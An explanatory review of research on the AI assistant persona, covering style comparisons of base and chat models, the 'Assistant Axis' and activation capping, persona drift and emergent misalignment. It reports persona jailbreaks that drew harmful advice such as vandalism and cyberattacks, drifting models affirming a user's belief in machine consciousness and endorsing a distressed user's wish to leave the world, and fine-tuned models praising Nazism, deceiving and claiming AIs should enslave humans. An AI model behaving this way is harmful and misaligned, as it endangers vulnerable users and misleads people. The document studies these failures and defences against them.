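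Llama 3.1 405B is the best case for studying the effect of training, because the study includes both its base version and a chat version made from it. The chat version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of these cluster at about −30 on dimension 1 (extremely informational) and 7.5 on dimension 4 (quite persuasive). These continuations are probably much alike, so the chat version's average mixes ordinary imitation with a different kind of failure. It would be misleading to read that average as a small shift in every text towards the assistant's style.

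Reinhart and colleagues (2025) also had base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama continue human texts. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version was much closer to the human style. Milička and colleagues note that their own results agree, so more than one group has found that instruction tuning moves a model away from human style when it continues a text.

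The two kinds of model got different prompts, though. The base models received only the text, while the chat models were also told to continue it "in the same manner and style", to write at least five thousand words and not to worry about facts. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) that the extra instructions were necessary because the chat models otherwise tended to analyse the text, summarize it or answer questions about it. Some of the stylistic difference may come from these instructions, particularly the demand for so many words.

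The chat models' habit of analysing the text is more interesting than the shift in style, because rewording a summary of a chapter can't turn it into the next chapter. But it doesn't refute the strong form of the register thesis. The chat format presents the text as a message from a user, and a person sent 500 words of somebody's memoir without explanation might well comment on it too. A base model might do the same if it saw the text in a transcript of an assistant at work.

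### Describing the situation instead of supplying a text

Nieth and colleagues object that continuing a text is too easy a test of register. The model already has 500 words in the right style and only needs to continue them, which mostly tests what it learned in pre-training. They instead described a situation and left the model to work out how people write or talk in it. For stories, the system prompt said that the model was a participant in an online creative writing forum. The other registers were everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow articles and BBC news.

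They tested seven instruction-tuned open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each register they compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones, all about 400 tokens long, using the same 67 features. Their measure compares the whole spread of the features rather than just the averages:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model).

Here k is the similarity of two texts, which is 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. If model texts resemble human texts as much as human texts resemble each other, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. A model that always wrote the same average news story would do badly, because its texts would resemble each other much more than human texts do.

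Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025, but every model differed from human texts by more than that in every register. Bigger models weren't reliably closer to human style. The Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and wikiHow articles. Conversation was especially hard to match, and all seven models sounded less involved than real speakers.

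In all five registers, every model used longer words than people do. With few exceptions, the models also used more nominalizations, such as "the implementation of" instead of "carrying out", and more present participle clauses, like the end of "The council approved the plan, marking a new chapter for the town". This fits what Reinhart and colleagues had found. Lin and colleagues' lists of words such as "However" and "Thank" would miss the nominalizations and participle clauses, since neither depends on any particular word.

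Human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news reports moved much closer to the human ones. In conversation, the same model did better with one example than with two or three.

In four of the five registers, the models' features also generally varied less from text to text than those of the human writers, though two models matched the human range in research papers. In the fifth register, conversation, the models varied more. *Digital accents* calls generative AI's failure to capture the breadth of human writing "homogeneity-by-design".

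Nieth and colleagues can't show how much of this comes from post-training. They left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions. They suggest that instruction tuning plays a part, since Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human style than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register but conversation. But the two models also differ in pre-training data and much else, so this is weak evidence.

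Their story prompt may also have made the models sound more like assistants, because it began each reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:" and few people on a writing forum open a story that way. Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of their conversation prompts and got almost the same ranking of models each time. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how the models would write without the chat format.

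### A register or an accent?

If the assistant's long words and participle clauses appear in stories, news and conversation alike, they don't depend much on the situation. In Halliday's terms, they look like variation by user, so an accent, which a speaker keeps both in court and at home, is a better comparison than a register.

The evidence on whether each company's models have a distinctive writing style is mixed. Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family wrote alike even when they differed greatly in size. In Milička and colleagues' test, models from the same company usually did not group together. The tasks may explain the difference. The 500 words of human prose used in Milička's test probably pull every model towards the same style, while the short descriptions used in Nieth's leave more room for a model's own style.

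A lasting change of style would weaken the comparison between a chat model and a professional who talks differently at work. A lawyer can stop sounding like a lawyer at home, but chat models often can't write like a memoirist even when told to. People can also lose stylistic range or never acquire it. Lüdeling and colleagues describe speakers of German in the United States who learned the language at home and use informal patterns in formal situations as well, many of whom never had much chance to learn the formal register. But a chat model's base model could write in many styles, so if the chat model really can't, training has reduced its range.

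But a model that fails to write in a style on request may still be able to write in it. Milička and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same weights and two different prompts. The first was a short instruction to continue the text. The second was the long, leaked system prompt that OpenAI had used for the model in ChatGPT, with a request to continue added after the text. The long prompt changed the style strongly and fairly evenly across all genres. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short prompt.

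Much of the ChatGPT style therefore depended on the prompt, as one would expect of a register. However, the long prompt moved the model further from human style, to near the bottom of the English ranking. The experiment is better evidence that a prompt can strengthen the assistant's style than that a prompt can remove it entirely. If the long prompt counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo's normal condition, the short prompt did remove some of that style.

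OpenAI also offered an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continued whatever text it received, with no system prompt or chat format. When Milička and colleagues sampled from its full token distribution, its output came very close to human style. The weak form of the register thesis predicts this, since the model had been through post-training and only the assistant context was missing. With greedy decoding, the same model ranked second to last, perhaps because it got stuck repeating itself, as several models did in Czech. OpenAI hasn't published how this version's training differed from the chat version's, so lighter training may also explain the close match to human style.

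The chat version differed from the base version mainly in fiction, while its journalism and academic writing stayed about the same. Assistants mostly write informational prose, as journalists and academics do, so the change of register had little effect in those genres. Averages over all genres therefore understate the change in fiction.

All the chat models in these studies wrote their texts in the assistant's turn, imitating other writers at a user's request, so their failures show the limits of the assistant's imitations. The weak form of the register thesis is about what the model writes outside that role. Llama 3.1 405B would be the natural model to test, because both its base and chat versions are public. One could give the chat version the same 500 words that the base version received, with no chat markers or instructions. If it then wrote like the base version, its stylistic range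 would have survived the training. If it still overused nominalizations, the training would have changed how the model writes outside the assistant role too.

In a comment on Helen Kelly-Holmes's *Artificial intelligence and the future of our sociolinguistic work* (2024), the linguistic anthropologists Gershon and colleagues (2024) think language models are good at registers because a register consists of elements that tend to occur together, which is what the models predict. But they say only that models can approximate some elements of stereotyped ways of speaking, and they want researchers to compare human and machine versions before using models to study registers. They also worry that models will standardize non-standard speech by fixing certain forms as its markers.

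Milička's and Nieth's groups have begun that comparison, and their findings partly support the worry about standardization, at least for chat models. Gershon and colleagues also contrast human speech, which responds to its context, with machine text, which comes from probabilities. This contrast seems too sharp, because the probabilities also depend on context, and 500 words of context were enough for the base version of Llama to match an author's style closely. But the model had only those words to go on, whereas a Copenhagen pupil who switches to integrated speech knows that a teacher is listening and may want to make a good impression. A base model can have a register in Biber's sense, by producing the right features together, without any such reason for using it.

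### When a change of style changes the argument

If Labov's picture fitted the assistant's prose, an assistant could restyle a text without changing its meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

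They used a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers to place each version of an essay on a map of meaning. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. Even the lightest instructions produced significant shifts. Positions on the map also depend on wording, so the shifts can't prove by themselves that the meaning changed.

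The edited sentences are better evidence. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps" from the conclusion. The reversed premise no longer supported the conclusion that America was not ready.

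Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have used it more.

None of these experiments included a base model, so they don't show that alignment training causes the drift towards neutral essays. A model could have learned the habit in pre-training from editorials and encyclopedia articles, which are often neutral too. But the experiments show that the assistant's prose style and the position it takes are hard to separate in practice. For example, restoring the student's point in the edited sentence about self-driving cars would require changing its meaning, not just its wording.

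## The Assistant Axis: a direction inside the model for the assistant persona

Readers of an essay that an assistant has edited can hardly separate the assistant's manner from the position it takes. Researchers with a model's weights can instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that the network's layers compute at each token. They have found directions in these numbers that are associated with traits such as flattery or malice, and in early 2026 one group found a direction for the assistant persona as a whole. If moving a model along that direction changes only its wording, that supports the register thesis, but if it also changes what the model will help people do, the persona is more than wording.

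### Subtracting one average from another

The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others. For each trait, an AI model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The researchers collect replies under both prompts, have another AI model rate how strongly each reply shows the trait, and keep the pairs whose ratings clearly differ. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, write the resulting direction at one layer as

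x = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ).

Pᵢ is the average activation over the tokens of the reply with the trait in pair i, Nᵢ is the same average for the reply without it, and n is the number of pairs. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. If they contained two, and flattering replies averaged (6, 2) and plain ones (2, 1), the direction for flattery would be (4, 1).

Researchers can measure how far a reply's activations point along such a direction, which is called the projection. They can also steer the model by adding βx to its activations while it writes, where β sets the strength. In the example, β = 0.5 adds (2, 0.5) at every token.

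*Persona Vectors* found directions for seven traits in two small chat models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical study of what in a language model might count as a mind, lists them as evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Impoliteness is mostly a matter of manner, but sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, is not.

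The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of replies, including unintended ones. If the flattering replies also contain more exclamation marks, the direction for flattery will partly represent exclamation marks. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, cite this risk as one reason not to trust a single averaged direction.

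### 275 roles and a default

Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters. They used three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and listed 275 roles with Claude's help, including consultants, gamers, oracles, ghosts and hives. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer it differently.

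An AI judge labeled each reply as full role-play, partial role-play (the model played the role but still called itself an AI), or no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues then averaged the model's activations over the full and partial replies separately. Because a role could yield two averages, they got between 377 and 463 per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the spread among the roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge of the consultants' end on this component, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

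So the biggest difference among the characters these models play is how much they resemble the assistant. Lu and colleagues defined a direction for this directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the fully played roles.

The Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.) In Qwen, traits at the assistant's end include "transparent" and "grounded", and traits at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic".

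Both averages come from the same chat model, so the axis separates the assistant from other characters the chat model can play. It does not directly measure what changed between the base model and the chat model. Anything the chat model carries into every role cancels out in the subtraction. For example, if training had made a model reluctant to lie in every role, the axis would not show that reluctance.

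### The same directions in the base model

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They gave it the replies that the chat model had written in its various roles and recorded the activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

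Lu and colleagues call the two sets of components nearly identical. That describes the first component better than the third, whose cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees. Even that is close agreement, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. The bigger limitation is that the base model only processed text and didn't generate any. It has to represent the difference between a consultant's reply and a ghost's to predict text well, but this experiment doesn't show which it would tend to write.

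The steering experiment is more informative. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times for each opening and steering strength. When the models were steered towards the assistant, more of the speakers in their completions were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

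This supports the register thesis's claim that the base model already had what it needed to be an assistant. It also fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects one of the characters the base model can already produce. But a model's dispositions depend on its usual position on the axis as well as on whether the axis exists. A chat model starts every conversation near the assistant end, whereas a base model's position depends on the text it is given.

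Beckmann and Butlin explain how training could cause such a shift. Some common fine-tuning methods can learn to add the same list of numbers to a layer's activations at every token. If that list points along an existing persona direction, the fine-tuned model is in effect always being steered along it. So training could change what a model does in every conversation without creating a new direction.

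### From role-play to harmful answers

To find out what the axis controls, Lu and colleagues first steered the chat models while they played roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, economist and debugger. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When steered somewhat away from the assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Llama's invented identities were human and nonhuman about equally often, and Gemma's were more often nonhuman.

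Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. When playing a judge, Gemma wrote "I am the gavel". In its account of the research, Anthropic suggests that this style may be what the average of all role-playing looks like when pushed to the extreme.

This doesn't prove much about conduct. The model said something false when it invented a birthplace, but it had been prompted to play an economist and may just have been playing the role more fully.

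Harmful requests are a better test. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These ones told the model to play a character who would go along with the request. They produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without the character. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate significantly. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because more often the model gave different advice. When Llama was playing an eco-extremist and the user asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering changed the actions the model recommended, so the axis affects conduct as well as manner.

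Lu and colleagues also tested whether the model's position on the axis predicts later behaviour without any steering. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to get 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the first reply lay from the assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Part of the remaining variation depends on the role, and the axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant but gives little information about which character it has moved to. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

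### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes the model at every token, whether or not it needs pushing. Lu and colleagues devised a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, the axis is (1, 0) and τ is 5. If h is (3, 7), its projection is 3, which is 2 below τ. The minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2 along the axis and h becomes (5, 7). If h is (8, 7), its projection is 3 above τ. The minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so h doesn't change. The second number stands for everything else the network is computing, and it stays at 7 in both cases.

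Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's average projection and applied the cap at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

The layers and the value of τ were chosen using the same jailbreaks and tests used to measure the result, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit of capping. These jailbreaks also work by changing the persona, which is what capping prevents. Even so, a 60% cut from a success rate of at least 65% leaves more than a quarter of the attacks working, so some of what makes a model comply with a harmful request must lie outside this direction.

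### Persona drift

A model can move away from the assistant's end of the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind for up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to the assistant's end when helping with coding and writing, but they moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift.

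In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end of the axis, wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered the questions about consciousness more cautiously, and Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

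To find out what causes drift, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant persona. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

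This resembles a register. A doctor who turns from a colleague to a frightened child changes register at once, no matter how long the doctor and the colleague have been talking.

But the statistics don't quite establish it. A message from the tenth turn of a therapy conversation also reveals what kind of conversation came before it, so a prediction from the latest message partly uses the history as well. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because, if a user's successive messages are much alike, there is little real change between replies to predict, and most of the measured change will be noise. A cleaner test would vary the history while keeping the latest message the same.

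Beckmann and Butlin did this on a small scale. When a model writes a new token, it draws on stored results from its processing of earlier tokens. They took a long conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, and shifted these stored results by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, only at the tokens of the model's own past replies. The words of the conversation stayed the same. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the shift, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the shift it called itself a language model every time. On twelve other questions, the shift lowered the average score for acting like the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This was one conversation with one model, but it suggests that the model's own earlier replies help keep a persona in place.

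In a second experiment with the same conversation, Beckmann and Butlin capped the activations along the axis only while the model was writing. Because the readings during the user's turns hardly changed, they infer that the axis tracks the user during those turns and the model's own persona only while it replies. Even if they are right, the assistant's preferences could still persist elsewhere in the activations during the user's turns.

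In another conversation, Qwen's behavior changed along with its position on the axis. The user used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about researching investments, and Qwen's position returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next made a harmful request, for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the samples.

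If the assistant is a register, refusing is part of it, as Halliday's definition would allow. The weak form of the register thesis includes the further claim that the base model's old dispositions show once the assistant context is gone. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the drifting chat models with their base models, so the unpleasant companions in these conversations may just as well be characters that post-training shaped or created.

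### The persona in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computes a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. If the model had the same assistant persona in every language, the axes should be nearly parallel.

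The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, averaging 0.74. Two separate runs had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so chance variation between runs explains only a small part of the difference between languages. Languages with more pages on the web had axes closer to the English one. They also had longer axes, meaning the default assistant was further from the average role. Yoo and colleagues found the same trends in Gemma 2 27B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

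Chinese was the exception in Qwen. It is common on the web and had the longest axis of any language, but that axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include some rule-following, because Qwen models refuse to answer or answer falsely when asked about politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They couldn't test this because they didn't have the training data.

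In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average position was below the capping floor that suits English. Using that floor in Swahili or Thai would therefore alter ordinary replies, including those that need no correction.

The axes differed less in their effect on conduct than the angles between them suggest. Yoo and colleagues combined a well-known persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages, and the model gave clear and useful help 51% of the time. Strong steering towards the assistant lowered this to 23%. Steering away from the assistant along the axis from the language in use raised harmful help by only about two percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. The part the axes share seems to account for most of their effect on harmful answers. The parts that differ could reflect how an assistant sounds in each language, or aspects of its character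 that these requests didn't test.

The translations and the judging are possible weak points, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts without human checks and AI judges read the replies in all 31 languages. The axes for languages with little web text also rest on fewer examples, because the model fully played its roles in only 38% of replies in those languages, compared with 82% in the most common ones.

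### Tone, character or both

The Assistant Axis almost certainly encodes some tone, since strong steering produces mystical prose whatever the question, and the far end of the axis includes many poets and bards. The change from vandalism to boycotts shows that it also encodes more than tone. It is harder to tell whether tone could be separated from the rest, and the best evidence on that comes from other persona directions.

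Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B while it played economic games, where they could compare its words with its choices. Steering it along one direction, towards altruism, changed both. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The word "kind" appeared about once per reply with strong steering and almost never without steering.

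The forgiveness direction had a different effect. In a game where the other player had betrayed the model before, an AI judge rated the steered replies as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but cautiously sent only about $30. Sun and Zhang had computed both directions in the same way, so a direction named after a moral trait may mostly affect what the model says rather than what it does. The harm ratings in the study by Lu and colleagues also came from an AI judge, but that judge agreed with a human on 92% of 200 answers, and it was asked whether an answer was harmful, not how virtuous it sounded.

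Malik and ElSherief tried to improve on the subtraction. They trained a simple classifier to tell whether a prompt contained a persona instruction, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace, which can be strengthened or weakened. In Llama 3 8B, doing so changed emoji use by −54% and +71%, but refusals by only −4% and +1%, which was not statistically significant. Refusals also hardly changed in Qwen2.5 7B. These results suggest that style is easier to adjust than conduct, but the test questions were math problems, where a refusal has little to do with values. Also, the expression of a frustrated persona, which Malik and ElSherief class as behavioural too, fell by 53% in Qwen.

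Other steering studies also suggest that style is easier to steer than disposition. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that bullet points, step-by-step answers and formal or informal tone were among the most steerable traits in both models it tested. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions for the Big Five personality traits were useful for detecting personality, but that explicit cues in the prompt consistently overrode them during steering.

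Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which steering along persona directions worked in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones. They interpret these directions as switches that select how the model then processes a question, since a direction that only adjusted wording should still work near the output. This argument applies less well to the Assistant Axis, because capping worked best in fairly late layers (46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama).

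Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for the assistant's manner separately from the rest of the persona. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They compared Gemma-3-4B as the default assistant, as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and as a writer of stories. Heavy filtering left 529 features across three layers. The researchers steered the model with each one and had an AI judge describe the effect. Dozens of features changed the tone, making it formal, childlike or gritty. Fifteen brought out the assistant by adding offers of help, comments on the task or the idea of being an AI. None of them added only the assistant's way of speaking.

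This is only modest evidence against the view that the assistant is a manner of speaking, because the filters may have discarded a feature for pure assistant style. Danilov and colleagues instead trace the assistant's manner to the absence of what they call immersive simulation mode, in which the model speaks as a character. One feature of this mode was active in 4% of the default assistant's samples overall, but in 23% of those in which the user expressed stress. They regard it as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

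They also found a feature that makes the model comfort and validate the user. It was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four roles, including the dog, but almost never for characters in stories. Such a feature would largely cancel out when Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role from the assistant, so the axis may understate how much of the assistant's character persists when the model plays other roles.

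In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices. They then added this direction at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. With strong steering, the model picked the first task about 99% of the time, but only about 1% of the time when they swapped the signs. When the model was acting as the default assistant, activations along this direction were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. With a prompt for an evil persona, they were higher for the harmful tasks. A model can therefore have an internal direction that represents its preferences rather than its tone, and those preferences depend on which persona is active.

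If the assistant were a mask over a single unchanged character, traces of that character's preferences might appear under every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for such shared traces in seven personas and found no clear sign of them. Their linear methods could miss a subtler influence, so the result is only modest evidence against an unchanged underlying character.

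## Narrow training that changes conduct everywhere

Unlike steering, whose effects end when it stops, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In February 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds several new ones.

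### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. On new coding requests, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used one AI judge to score the answers for harm and another to filter out incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In these answers, the tuned model praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes and claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

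The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The 20% figure is somewhat high because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions the original team had fixed in advance.

Control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but showed no comparable malice elsewhere. The insecure-code models still refused most such requests, so they had not simply stopped refusing.

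If the training had changed only the model's wording, we would not expect its conduct to change so broadly. The training answers consist of code, with no greetings, hedges or transitions to imitate. A model that learned only what such answers look like might write more code, or worse code. In the control where users asked for insecure code, the answers were the same, but the result was different.

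In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. The original model had suggested freelance work, but the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Rewording could not turn one list into the other, because they recommend different actions.

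The insecure-code models differed from the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how often a model violates ethical norms when making decisions in social situations, and they were also more willing to deceive. A change in manner of speaking explains these results less well than it explains the models' answers about ruling the world, which may only show that they learned to talk like a film villain.

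### Did the base model show through?

A defender of the weak form of the register thesis could more plausibly reply that the fine-tuning may have worn away the assistant persona and exposed the dispositions underneath. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more.

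But the effect also occurs in a base model, which has no alignment training to wear away. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because the tuned models answered every question with code. The researchers therefore had to embed the questions in a web application, where a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

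Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, all of it in a few narrow areas. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. The absence of safety training therefore does not fully explain the malice.

### Features for a toxic persona and a helpful one

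Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on pre-training text and used it to find out what the fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared how active each feature was before and after training on bad advice, steered the model with 1,000 of the features whose activity had grown most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in pre-training documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed them. The model seems to have learned this kind of character during pre-training, and tuning on bad advice made the character more active.

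Several of the other features represent sarcasm, which most people would consider a manner of speaking. Steering with one of them also changed the content of the model's answers, making them factually wrong. Steering with the toxic persona feature, by contrast, led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. Because a reward carries so little information, they suspect the training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

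OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looks at the features that weakened most during training on bad advice. Many of them relate to answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the one that had weakened most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. In chats, this feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's message. In web documents, it is most active on instructional prose that resembles ChatGPT's default tone.

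So the feature that looks most like an assistant register also restored the assistant's good conduct. But weakening many of the features that best restored good conduct did little to make the original model malicious, and weakening the top one only made its answers whimsical. A model can apparently lose some of the assistant's manner without becoming harmful.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much persona and style overlap in the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same replies after a system prompt that called the speaker reckless and again after one that called the speaker cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subject areas, extracted the main directions, and repeated the procedure with contrasts in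 style. About 82% of the core shared by the persona directions lay outside the corresponding core for style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was nothing left to generalize. Adding the persona directions to the model without the harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, and this result doesn't have that problem. Both results come from a single model that had already been through post-training.

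### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters based on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This character's traits largely determine what the AI assistant does.

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Someone who puts a security hole in another person's code without mentioning it is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, so training on such answers makes the assistant more like a saboteur. The same reasoning applies to a harmless case, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century author might.

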